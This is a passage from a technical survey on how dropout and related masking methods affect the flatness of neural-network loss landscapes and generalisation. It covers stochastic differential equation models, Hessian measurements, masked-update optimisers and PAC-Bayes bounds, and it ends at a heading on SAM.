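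*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, keeps the randomness in the description instead of averaging it into a loss. It approximates training with dropout by a stochastic differential equation, which adds continuous random pushes to a smooth downhill motion. In its simplest form, the equation is

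dw = −∇L_eff(w) dt + √ε Σ(w)^½ dB,

where one training step takes a time ε and B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. The paper argues that Σ resembles the Hessian, so the noise is largest in the directions where the loss curves most.

For squared loss and a single training example, we can see where the resemblance comes from. If a mask gives output f_m and error e_m, the gradient is e_m∇f_m. At a minimum of the effective loss these gradients average zero, so

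Σ = E_m[e_m² ∇f_m∇f_mᵀ],

while the Hessian of the effective loss is

E_m[∇f_m∇f_mᵀ + e_m∇²f_m].

The two matrices are approximately proportional if the squared error is about the same for all masks and the last term is small. In the example with two hidden units, Σ is exactly one ninth of this Hessian, because the error is ⅓ or −⅓ for every mask that keeps a unit. In general the squared error varies between masks, so the match is only approximate.

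To see how such noise could move the weights to a flatter region, picture a valley whose floor has zero loss and whose walls have curvature λ. At a distance x from the floor, the loss is ½λx². Noise with variance v pushes the weights away from the floor and the gradient pulls them back, so x² settles at an average of about εv/(2λ). If λ changes along the valley at a rate λ′, the loss also slopes along the valley by ½λ′x². The average push toward the flatter end is therefore

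½λ′ × εv/(2λ) = ελ′v/(4λ).

If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, v = cλ, the push is εcλ′/4 and lowers λ. With many directions, it lowers the sum of their curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian. If v is constant, the push lowers ln λ instead and becomes weak where the valley is very sharp. Noise can therefore push the weights towards flat regions without being aligned with the Hessian, but alignment determines which measure of sharpness the push lowers and makes the push stronger in sharp regions.

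Shalova and colleagues prove versions of both cases for very small learning rates. Label noise, which adds a random error to the correct answers at each step, has a covariance exactly proportional to the Hessian on the zero-loss set, and it makes the weights drift toward a smaller Hessian trace. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions makes the weights wander randomly along the set and also drift toward a smaller sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues.

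No comparably general proof exists for dropout. The ICLR paper derives the resemblance between Σ and the Hessian using several approximations, then reports experiments in which the noise was larger in sharper directions throughout training. These results are evidence for the alignment, but they do not establish that the noise rather than the penalty made the solutions flatter.

### How fast the weights drift

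The limit theorems of Shalova and colleagues compare the speeds of the different effects. Let σ² be the variance of the random factors that the method injects, which for dropout is (1 − p)/p. When ε and σ² are small, the weights reach the zero-loss set after about 1/ε steps. After that, dropout moves them along the set through its penalty at a rate of εσ² per step. Label noise moves them at a rate of ε²σ². With ε = 0.01 and a drop rate of 0.01, the time scales are:

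| Process | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|
| Reaching the zero-loss set, 1/ε | 100 |
| Drift from the dropout penalty, 1/(εσ²) | 9,900 |
| Drift from label noise with the same σ², 1/(ε²σ²) | 990,000 |

Minibatch noise causes no drift on either of the last two time scales. At a perfect fit, the gradient is zero for every example, so it makes no difference which examples a minibatch contains. Dropout does cause drift, because the subnetworks still make errors where the full network fits perfectly. The proof assumes that each example enters each minibatch independently. Adding such minibatches to dropout does not change this drift.

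In this limit, the penalty has a larger effect than the noise, because the penalty shifts the average update, while the random parts of successive updates largely cancel. In our two-unit example, the noise also acts at a rate proportional to ε², so reducing the learning rate weakens the noise much more than it weakens the penalty.

But the penalty can dominate only in directions in which it changes. Shalova and colleagues give the example of the model f(x) = Σ_j (u_j² − v_j²)x_j. The dropout penalty depends only on the coefficients u_j² − v_j², whereas label noise lowers u_j² + v_j². A coefficient of 1 can come from u² = 1 and v² = 0 or from u² = 5.5 and v² = 4.5. The dropout penalty is the same for both, but u² + v² is ten times larger for the second. Where the penalty does not change, as with the balance between layers, a slower effect of the noise may be the only one left. The theorem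 for dropout does not cover a long enough period of training to describe this slower effect.

These results are compatible with the experiments of Wei and colleagues, which were far from the limit. Their drop rate of 0.4 gives σ² = 0.67, and they used a learning rate of 30 with clipped gradients. At finite steps and with this much noise, there is no reason to expect the ε² effects to be negligible. The theorems also describe training near a perfect fit, while language models trained with dropout normally keep a loss well above zero.

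### Linear regression

*Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) studies linear regression, a case simple enough to follow both the average and the covariance of the weights during training. The dropout penalty in this case is a weighted sum of squared weights. Clara and colleagues show that the masks also interact with gradient descent and add randomness to the weights, so the common summary that dropout is equivalent to adding this penalty to the loss is too simple.

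Suppose two inputs both equal 1, the right answer is 1 and p = 0.5. The effective loss is lowest with weights (⅓, ⅓). At these weights, the subnetworks still have the errors shown in the table above, so the gradients under individual masks are not zero. With a constant learning rate, the weights therefore keep fluctuating around the penalised solution. The Hessian of a linear model with squared loss is the same at all weights, so the noise adds variance without leading to a flatter solution.

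Clara and colleagues also analyse a simplified form of dropout that converges to the ordinary least-squares solution. In this version, the full model makes the prediction and the mask only selects which weights each step updates. At the least-squares solution the full gradient is zero, so every masked update is zero. This removes both the penalty and the remaining fluctuations.

### Very wide networks

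The balance between penalty and noise also depends on the network's width. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) analyses networks with one hidden layer of n units, whose output is the average of the units' values φ_i. The networks are trained on the squared loss, with the gradient multiplied by n so that each unit still learns at a reasonable speed when n is large.

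Each unit contributes φ_i/n to the output, so the exact formula for the dropout penalty gives

R = (1 − p)/(2p) × Σ_i (φ_i/n)² = (1 − p)/(2pn) × the average of φ_i².

For 4,000 units with an average squared value of 1 and p = 0.5, this is only 0.000125. As the width n grows, the penalty vanishes unless p shrinks like 1/n, so that each step keeps a bounded number of units. Each kept unit's step is scaled by ε/p, so the learning rate must also shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Chizat and colleagues consider such learning rates impractical.

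Their phase diagram classifies the limits by two numbers, ε/p for the effect of randomly updating units and 1/(np) for the penalty:

| Learning rate ε | ε/p | 1/(np) | Behaviour in the limit of infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Positive | Zero | Units update at random, in discrete steps |
| Goes to zero | Positive | Zero | Units update at random times |
| Goes to zero | Zero | Zero | Ordinary gradient flow, with no effect of dropout |
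| Goes to zero | Zero | Positive | Gradient flow with the dropout penalty |
| Goes to zero | Positive | Positive | Both effects, plus noise in the output |

They prove the first four cases and give an informal argument for the last. The ratio of the two numbers is nε, which reconciles this result with that of Shalova and colleagues. The penalty dominates when the width is fixed and the learning rate goes to zero, while the random updates dominate when the learning rate is fixed and the width goes to infinity. The wide-network limits hold for a bounded training time, so a weak penalty could still matter in much longer training.

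In the first two cases, a subnetwork contains so many units that its output is almost the same as the full network's. The mask then matters only in the update, where a random share p of the units take steps 1/p times as long. Chizat and colleagues suggest that, apart from any effect on flatness, this may let individual units change more than the sharpness of the loss would otherwise allow. Very long steps by all units at once could overshoot and raise the loss, but if only a few randomly chosen units take them, the combined change in the output stays moderate.

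They also compared the effects in a network with 4,000 hidden units that distinguished two classes of MNIST digits. Applying the mask only when computing the update worked almost as well as full dropout, which uses the same mask when computing the output too. The small difference is the effect of the penalty. Using an independent mask when computing the output did not help and sometimes hurt.

Structural dropout is further from this limit. A transformer with 16 droppable layers has only 16 parts, and each can change the output considerably, so the argument that the penalty vanishes because each part contributes very little does not apply.

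### Masking only the update

Masking only the update isolates the noise in any network, because training never evaluates a subnetwork. The effective loss therefore equals the ordinary loss, and the dropout penalty is zero. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (Joo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests this in language models. Its method, SkipUpdate, computes the full gradient and uses a standard optimiser to compute an update Δ_b for each block b of weights. For each block, it multiplies the update by 1/p and applies it with probability p, and otherwise leaves the block unchanged.

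The average update is the same as without masks, but the average loss after the update is not. Write the masked update as (m_b/p)Δ_b, where m_b is 1 or 0. To second order, the loss after the step is

L(w) − Σ_b (m_b/p) ∇_bLᵀΔ_b + ½ Σ_b Σ_c (m_b m_c/p²) Δ_bᵀH_bcΔ_c,

where H_bc contains the second derivatives with one weight from block b and one from block c. Since m_b/p averages 1, the first sum does not change on average. The terms with two different blocks do not change either, because their masks are independent. For b = c, however, m_b²/p² averages 1/p, so masking adds

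(1 − p)/(2p) × Σ_b Δ_bᵀH_bbΔ_b.

The factor is the same as in the dropout penalty, but it multiplies the curvature along the update instead of along the weights or activations. For example, suppose the loss is 5a², a is 0.1, and the full update would move a to 0. With p = 0.5, the masked update either leaves a at 0.1 or moves it to −0.1. The loss is 0.05 in both cases, and the formula also gives ½ × 0.1² × 10 = 0.05.

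Joo and colleagues interpret the term as a regulariser that steers training toward flatter regions. The derivation does not show this. It gives the expected loss after one step, and the optimiser's update is not designed to make this term small. In the example, masking only makes the step worse. A preference for flat regions would have to emerge over many steps, as in the valley above. With gradient descent on all the data, the noise also vanishes wherever the gradient is zero, so it cannot cause drift along the zero-loss set.

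Joo and colleagues trained a language model with 130 million weights on C4, a large collection of web text, using the optimiser RMSProp and p = 0.5.

| Updates masked | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 22.64 |
| Whole blocks | 21.81 |
| Columns of weight matrices | 21.78 |
| Single weights | 21.73 |

Noise without any dropout penalty can therefore improve a network. When whole blocks are masked, the formula includes all the curvature within each block, but when single weights are masked, it includes only the diagonal of the Hessian. The two kinds of masking gave almost equal results, which gives little support to the idea that curvature within blocks explains the gain. Joo and colleagues suggest that RMSProp, which scales each weight separately, can make little use of that curvature.

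The gain may also have little to do with overfitting. The 20,000 training steps covered about 2.6 billion tokens, a small part of C4, so the model had little opportunity to memorise repeated text. A lower validation perplexity here can mean that the model learned faster.

The paper's largest gains come from Magma, a variant that also shrinks a block's update when the current gradient is poorly aligned with the average of recent ones. In a model with a billion weights, RMSProp with Magma reached a perplexity of 13.19, compared with 16.35 for the widely used optimiser Adam and 14.52 for the newer Muon. Magma changes the average update as well as its variance, so these gains do not measure the effect of noise alone.

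## Measured flatness of networks trained with dropout

Theory alone does not show whether dropout makes a network flatter. The dropout penalty can leave the trace of the Hessian unchanged or raise it, and the noise lowers the trace only in some networks. So researchers have measured the flatness of trained networks, mostly small ones with dropout on single units.

### Loss curves, traces and eigenvalues

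The simplest method moves the weights along a random direction and plots the loss. Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021), in *Dropout in training neural networks*, used a version that adjusts the direction to the size of the weights:

1. Draw a direction d with one random Gaussian entry for each weight.
2. Rescale the part of d that belongs to each convolutional filter so that it is as long as the filter itself. In a fully connected network, do this for each layer.
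3. Plot L(w + αd) for a range of values of α. The more slowly the curve rises, the flatter the solution.

The rescaling in step 2 addresses the objection that sharpness can change while the predictions stay the same. In the network with one hidden unit, f(x) = abx, the rescaled direction at (10, 0.1) is (±10, ±0.1). Moving along it changes both weights by the same percentage as the corresponding move from (1, 1), so the two solutions have identical loss curves, although their traces differ by a factor of fifty.

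A random direction mostly reflects the average curvature, so this method can miss a few very sharply curved directions. If one of a million perpendicular directions has a curvature of 1,000 and the others have none, the curvature along a random direction of length 1 averages 0.001.

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace. It draws a vector v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1 and computes

vᵀHv = Σ_i H_ii + Σ_{i≠j} v_i v_j H_ij.

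The second sum averages to zero over many draws, which leaves the trace. The method requires only the product Hv, not the full Hessian. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) uses such products to compute the largest eigenvalue. The simplest procedure, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by H and rescales it to length 1. The vector turns toward the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value.

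The trace of the Hessian does not show whether the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, and the largest eigenvalue measures only the sharpest direction. Both also change when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to compensate, even though the network still computes the same function.

Some measures of flatness fail even in simple cases. *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022) compared several on artificial quadratic losses with 100 weights. When the average eigenvalue fell from 100 to 1, most measures reflected the change, but ε-sharpness (based on the largest rise in loss within a small region) and a measure of the Hessian's effective dimension did not.

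With cross-entropy, curvature also shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, so a network can become flatter without changing the class it predicts for any image.

### Measuring with dropout on or off

The flatness of a network trained with dropout can be measured on the effective loss, with dropout on, or on the ordinary loss, with dropout off. In the network with one hidden unit, the trace of the Hessian is (a² + b²)/p for the effective loss and a² + b² for the ordinary loss. With p = 0.5, the trace at the same weights is twice as large with dropout on. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) measures curvature with dropout off, because networks normally make predictions that way.

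With dropout off, however, the weights are usually not at a minimum of the loss being measured. Suppose the network with one hidden unit starts from balanced weights and training minimises the effective loss. The output then ends up at p instead of the correct answer, 1, and the Hessian of the ordinary loss changes as follows:

| Survival probability p | Weights a = b | Eigenvalues | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
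| 1 (no dropout) | 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.9 and −0.7 | 0.2 |

Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the trace to a fifth of its value but raises the largest eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.9. The trace is small at p = 0.1 only because the negative eigenvalue cancels most of the positive one. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) says that negative eigenvalues complicate measures of flatness and that researchers typically use only some of the positive ones.

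### Four networks with and without dropout

Zhang, Zhou and Xu trained four networks with and without dropout and plotted the loss along a rescaled random direction. Zhang and Xu presented these comparisons again in 2022.

| Network | Training data | p | Test accuracy with dropout | Test accuracy without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 units | MNIST | 0.8 and 0.5 | 98.7% | 98.1% |
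| VGG-9 | 2,048 images from CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 60.6% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-20 | All 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 54.7% | 34.1% |
| Small transformer | 2,048 English–German examples from Multi30k | 0.9 | 49.3% | 34.7% |

In all four cases, the loss rose more slowly around the network trained with dropout. The comparison is cleanest for the fully connected network and VGG-9, where training with and without dropout both brought the training loss close to zero. But dropout improved their accuracy by only 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points, and the results have no error bars.

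The gains are much larger for the ResNet and the transformer, but with dropout neither network reached a very small training error. Their flatter curves may therefore partly reflect a poorer fit, just as the trace in the one-unit example falls when the output shrinks.

The ResNet's baseline is also weak. A 110-layer ResNet that Hayou and Ayed trained on CIFAR-100 without dropping any layers reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 34.1% here. The greater depth may explain some of the difference, but a network that does so badly has unusual room to improve. Zhang, Zhou and Xu also perturbed only the first convolutional layer of the first block. In a standard ResNet-20, that layer has about 2,300 of more than 270,000 weights, so the curve shows little about the rest of the network. For the transformer, they describe perturbing only one query matrix in the decoder.

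The experiments used gradients computed on all the training data, which excludes minibatch noise and so isolates the effect of dropout, but makes the baseline less realistic. According to *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, small minibatches also lead to a lower maximum eigenvalue than large ones at a given learning rate. Ordinary minibatch training might therefore already produce some of the flatness attributed to dropout in these experiments.

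### Measurements of the Hessian

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm*, compared three ways of training a network on MNIST with minibatches of 128 images. The network had three hidden layers of 500 units, or about 900,000 weights in total. They trained it five times each with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with dropout at p = 0.8, and with Gaussian noise added to the weights. The trace of the Hessian was smallest with dropout throughout training.

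Weight noise is a demanding comparison because it penalises the trace directly. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the average loss by about ½σ²Tr(H). The comparison used only one noise level, σ = 0.03, and stronger noise might have lowered the trace further. The trace also depends on the relative scale of the weights in different layers, so part of the difference could come from a rescaling that changes no predictions.

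The largest Hessian eigenvalue also generally falls as the drop rate rises, according to *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, which averages it over three runs at each of several rates. Test accuracy improved slightly up to a drop rate of 0.2, but at much higher rates it got worse even though the eigenvalue was still small. Dropout can therefore make a network flatter by this measure without improving its test accuracy, although very high drop rates also make the training data harder to fit.

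Zhang, Li and colleagues also measured how closely the dropout noise follows the curvature by computing the cosine similarity between the noise's covariance matrix and the Hessian. The similarity is 1 when the two matrices are proportional. It stayed above 0.85 in a small fully connected network and above 0.7 in VGG-16, while random matrices with the same eigenvalues had a similarity of about 0.0008. To keep the computation feasible, they included only 2,500 weights of the small network and 1,728 of VGG-16.

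Zhang, Zhou and Xu found a similar alignment in networks they trained without dropout, adding masks only to sample the gradients, so the alignment is not evidence that dropout led training to a flat region.

### Separating the penalty from the learning-rate term

Zhang and Xu tested which effect of dropout makes the solution flatter, the dropout penalty or the term that grows with the learning rate. They again used their network with 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 MNIST images, now with four modified losses:

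| Loss | Dropout penalty | Learning-rate term |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss plus the penalty | Present | Absent |
| Dropout loss minus the learning-rate term | Present | Removed |
| Ordinary loss plus the learning-rate term | Absent | Present |
| Dropout loss minus the penalty | Removed | Present |

Each effect is thus isolated in two ways, by adding it to ordinary training and by subtracting the other effect from dropout training. Zhang and Xu tested several drop rates, with learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05. Both losses that included the penalty gave almost the same test accuracy as dropout, whereas the learning-rate term alone gave only slightly better accuracy than ordinary training.

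To compare flatness, they computed the ordinary loss along straight lines in weight space between pairs of trained networks. The loss stayed close to zero between the two networks trained with the penalty, and between the two trained with the learning-rate term. On lines that joined one network of each kind, the loss rose more slowly near the network trained with the penalty. They concluded from this that the penalty matters more for flatness.

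But a plot along a single line can hide large differences in curvature. In the network with one hidden unit, the line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) passes through the weights (1 + 9α, 1 − 0.9α), where α runs from 0 to 1. The output is 1 + 8.1α(1 − α), which is symmetric about the midpoint, so both ends look equally flat on the plot. Yet the trace is 2 at one end and 100.01 at the other. The ablation therefore shows that the penalty gave flatter solutions along the lines tested, but it cannot show that the trace or the largest eigenvalue was smaller.

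Zhang and Xu's setting also favours the penalty over the noise, because they applied dropout only to the last hidden layer, where the penalty formula is exact for squared loss, and used fairly small learning rates, which weaken the noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared dropout with training on the effective loss alone, using a small network and 1,000 MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. At a learning rate of 0.005 and p = 0.9, test accuracy was nearly the same. At a learning rate of 1 and p = 0.3, dropout did better for most of training. The noise can therefore improve accuracy when the learning rate and drop rate are high, but they did not measure its effect on flatness in this comparison.

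### Dropping whole layers

Far fewer measurements exist for structural dropout. *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets* (2023) estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian for ResNet-18, trained with and without DropPath and other methods. The training data were distilled, so a small artificial dataset replaced a much larger real one. The paper also plotted the loss over the plane of the two steepest directions and concluded that DropPath contributed most to smoothing the loss landscape.

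This is direct evidence that structural dropout can reduce curvature, including in steep directions that a random slice can miss. But distilled data are unusual because a large network can very easily overfit such a tiny dataset. There appear to be no comparable published measurements for DropBlock or LayerDrop, including in work from 2025 and 2026.

The best-known evidence for dropping layers concerns test error. Hayou and Ayed trained a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth, using their 1/√L scaling, and averaged four runs per setting. They compared the uniform and linear rules for survival probabilities at the same mean depth.

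| Average share of blocks kept | CIFAR-10 error, uniform rule | CIFAR-10 error, linear rule | CIFAR-100 error, uniform rule | CIFAR-100 error, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no dropping) | 6.37% | 6.37% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.8 | 5.7% | 6.1% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| 0.7 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 28.4% | 36.5% |
| 0.3 | 7.7% | – | 31.4% | – |
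| 0.1 | 17.2% | – | 55.2% | – |

Dropping 10% or 20% of the blocks lowered the error by 0.67 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 point on CIFAR-100. These improvements are clear, since the standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.3 points. They show that stochastic depth regularises the network, but Hayou and Ayed did not measure flatness and only infer it from their penalty formula.

The error does not always fall as the penalty gets stronger either. For fixed weights, the penalty is strongest at p = 0.5, where the error was higher than when no blocks were dropped. This doesn't rule out a benefit from flatness, because subnetworks with half of the blocks may be too shallow to fit the data well.

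The table also compares the two rules at the same mean depth, and the uniform rule did at least as well in every case. The linear rule does especially badly at an average of 0.5, because it then drops the last blocks almost every time and they hardly train. The comparison by Huang and colleagues favoured the linear rule but let it drop fewer blocks.

Hayou and Ayed also tried a third rule, which gives a layer a higher survival probability if the untrained network's loss is more sensitive to removing it. This rule did better than the uniform one when few layers survived. At an average survival probability of 0.1, the error was 15.4% instead of 17.2% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% instead of 55.2% on CIFAR-100. It did worse than the uniform rule at averages of 0.5 and above.

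### A fixed mask in fine-tuning

Random masks can also lower measured curvature for a reason unrelated to dropout. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned pretrained language models by training only a random selection of their weights, chosen once and kept throughout training. The other weights stayed in the network at their pretrained values. Training therefore always used the full network, with no dropout penalty or noise from changing masks.

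Xu and Zhang report that this kind of masking flattens the loss landscape. Using power iteration, they found that the norm of the Hessian, its largest absolute eigenvalue, was smaller when fewer weights were trainable. This was true before and after training on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment.

Before training, however, all these networks have the same weights and make the same predictions. In the paper's theory, the Hessian covers only the trainable weights, so freezing weights makes it smaller by removing directions. In the network with one hidden unit, the largest eigenvalue at (1, 1) is 2 when both weights are trainable. If b is frozen, the Hessian is the second derivative with respect to a, which is 1. For linear regression with many more weights than examples, Xu and Zhang prove that training a random share p of the weights multiplies each eigenvalue by approximately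 p.

Lower curvature in the trainable directions lets training use much larger steps. When only 0.001% of the weights were trainable, the best learning rate was often 0.1, at which standard fine-tuning methods diverged. In a model with 13 billion weights, the average score over 11 tasks was 75.15 with 0.001% of the weights trainable and 75.82 with all of them trainable. Solutions also lay further from the pretrained weights when fewer weights were trainable, so training needed large steps to reach them.

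Masks that selected whole columns of weight matrices gave lower accuracy than masks that selected single weights, and their accuracy fell faster as the share of trainable weights shrank.

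## Whether flatter solutions generalise better

Dropout lowers some measures of curvature, at least in small networks. This explains its lower test error only if flatter networks generalise better because they are flat. Discussions of flatness often mix up three different claims:

- Flatness predicts generalisation. Among trained networks, the flatter ones tend to have smaller generalisation gaps.
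- Flatness is necessary. A network that isn't flat doesn't generalise.
- Flatness causes generalisation. Making a network flatter, with everything else unchanged, shrinks its generalisation gap.

The flatness account of dropout depends on flatness causing better generalisation. Flatness could predict generalisation, or even be necessary for it, without causing it.

### Precision and PAC-Bayes bounds

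Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the classic argument that flatter solutions generalise better in *Flat Minima* (1997). In a flat region, rounding the weights raises the loss only a little, so describing the network takes fewer bits. If the loss has curvature c in some weight, that weight can move by √(2ε/c) before the loss rises by ε. Reducing the curvature a hundredfold allows rounding ten times coarser, which saves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per weight.

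Short descriptions protect against overfitting because there are few of them. Suppose a network described by 100 bits fits 1,000 examples with two possible labels each. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰ such networks but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the examples. If the labels were random, the chance that any of these networks fitted them all would be at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, so a perfect fit is strong evidence of a real pattern.

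PAC-Bayes bounds make a similar idea precise for random networks. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution P over weights, called the prior. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and there are N independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

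Both averages are over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior.

Flatness enters the bound through the choice of Q. Let Q add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each trained weight, and let P be the same noise centred on zero. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²), so more noise gives a smaller divergence. But noise raises the average training loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. This trace is smaller for a flat network, so more noise can be added for the same increase in loss. The table compares two networks with zero training loss, ‖w‖² = 100, N = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. It uses roughly the best σ for each and ignores the small extra term needed when σ is chosen after training.

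| | Trace 0.1 | Trace 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise σ | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Rise in average training loss | 0.018 | 0.085 |
| Square-root term | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Bound on the average loss on new data | 0.053 | 0.242 |

This bound is the best theoretical case for flatness, but it depends on the size of the weights as well as on the trace, so flatness alone doesn't guarantee good generalisation. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a sharp network may still do well on new data even though its guarantee is weak.

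McAllester derived a bound specifically for dropout in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013). To draw a network from Q, one keeps each weight with probability p, adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the kept weights and sets the others to zero. The prior does the same starting from weights of zero. A dropped weight is zero under both distributions, so it adds nothing to the divergence, while a kept weight adds w_j²/2. On average, KL(Q‖P) = (p/2)‖w‖². For a loss between 0 and 1 and a constant λ > ½ chosen in advance, the bound is

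average loss on new data ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2λ)) × [average training loss + (λ/N)((p/2)‖w‖² + ln(1/δ))].

Suppose ‖w‖² = 10,000, N = 60,000, λ = 2, δ = 0.05 and the average training loss is 0.02. The bound is then 0.25 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 0.5. In practice, a lower p usually raises the subnetworks' training loss, which offsets some of this reduction.

This bound does not involve the Hessian, so its guarantee for dropout does not depend on flatness. The divergence depends only on each weight's chance of being kept, so it is the same even when one random draw removes a whole layer. However, the bound applies to randomly drawn subnetworks with added noise, whereas predictions normally come from the full network.

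### Correlations between flatness and the generalisation gap

Interest in flatness revived with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), in which Keskar and colleagues found that large minibatches led to sharper minima and higher test error than small ones. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Measures based on flatness predicted the generalisation gap better than those based on weight norms, margins or optimisation.

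Andriushchenko and colleagues found much weaker relationships in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They studied networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the image-and-text model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these networks were transformers. Even sharpness measures that adjust for the size of the weights did not correlate well with generalisation. These measures correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or hurt generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer errors on data that differed from the training set.

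These studies use Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of all pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A correlation of 0 means the measures agree on half of the pairs, and 0.8 means they agree on 90%.

One response to weak correlations is to measure flatness differently. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, proposed the soft rank of the Hessian,

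Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + λ),

where λ_i are the eigenvalues and λ is the strength of weight decay. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is much larger than λ and hardly at all if it is much smaller. For example, one direction with a curvature of 1,000 and a thousand directions with a curvature of 1 have the same trace. With λ = 0.01, their soft ranks are about 1 and 990.

The theory behind it concerns calibrated networks, whose predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. If such a network's errors and uncertainty are also uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs, its expected generalisation gap is at most about the soft rank divided by the number of training examples, provided that number is large. The bound is nearly exact when weight decay is weak. For other networks, the estimate has to be multiplied by the ratio of squared error to uncertainty, but the training data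 don't give a reliable estimate of this ratio if the network has overfitted.

Shoham and colleagues tested this on small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on 5,000 to 20,000 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They approximated the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions depend on the weights.

| Measure | Kendall correlation with the generalisation gap | Pairs in the same order |
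|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

The soft rank did far better than the two usual measures, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The networks differed in weight decay, which appears in the soft rank's formula but not in the other two. They also differed in dataset and training-set size, so some of the correlation may reflect task difficulty.

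Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measured how unevenly curvature is distributed. They divide the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum and compute the negative Rényi entropy of the result,

−(1/(1 − α)) × ln Σ_i (λ_i/Tr H)^α.

With α = 0.5, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give −0.69, while 1.9 and 0.1 give −0.36, which counts as sharper even though the trace is the same. Eigenvalues of 100 and 100 also give −0.69, so the quantity does not measure how steeply the loss rises overall.

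Zhang and colleagues report that their measure correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the trace, SAM's measure and several others did. They tested ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They plotted the results for the α that gave the highest correlation, which makes their measure look better than it would with an α fixed in advance, although they also tuned the radius in SAM's measure.

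Both studies support the claim that some property of the Hessian predicts generalisation, but they give little support to the usual account of dropout, which concerns how much the loss rises when the weights move. Halving every eigenvalue would flatten the minimum without changing the Rényi measure, and it would barely change the soft rank if the curvatures were far above λ.

### Flat networks that overfit

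Under cross-entropy, a network can become flat just by becoming extremely confident. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, turned this into a proof. They considered ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, trained on n evenly spaced examples with two possible labels. For any labels, even random ones, some network gives every training example the right label with a score of size γ, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at most a constant times

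(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

The expression tends to zero as γ grows, because the exponential dominates. For n = 100, it is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.00000003 at γ = 30. A network that has memorised pure noise can therefore be arbitrarily flat. By contrast, earlier work had shown that with squared loss, networks of this kind must be sharp if they fit noisy labels exactly.

This disproves the claim that flatness guarantees generalisation, but Qiao and Wang also give conditions under which flat networks do generalise. If the outputs are bounded and the length of the weight vector grows more slowly than n, the generalisation gap goes to zero. Flatness then improves the guarantee in the region between inputs whose labels are uncertain. If the network also fits the data there at least as well as the true function does, its excess loss falls roughly as n^(−2/5), the fastest rate possible for functions of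 this kind. In their simulations, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not reach the pathological solutions, especially with many examples, and larger learning rates gave smoother functions.

### SAM as an intervention

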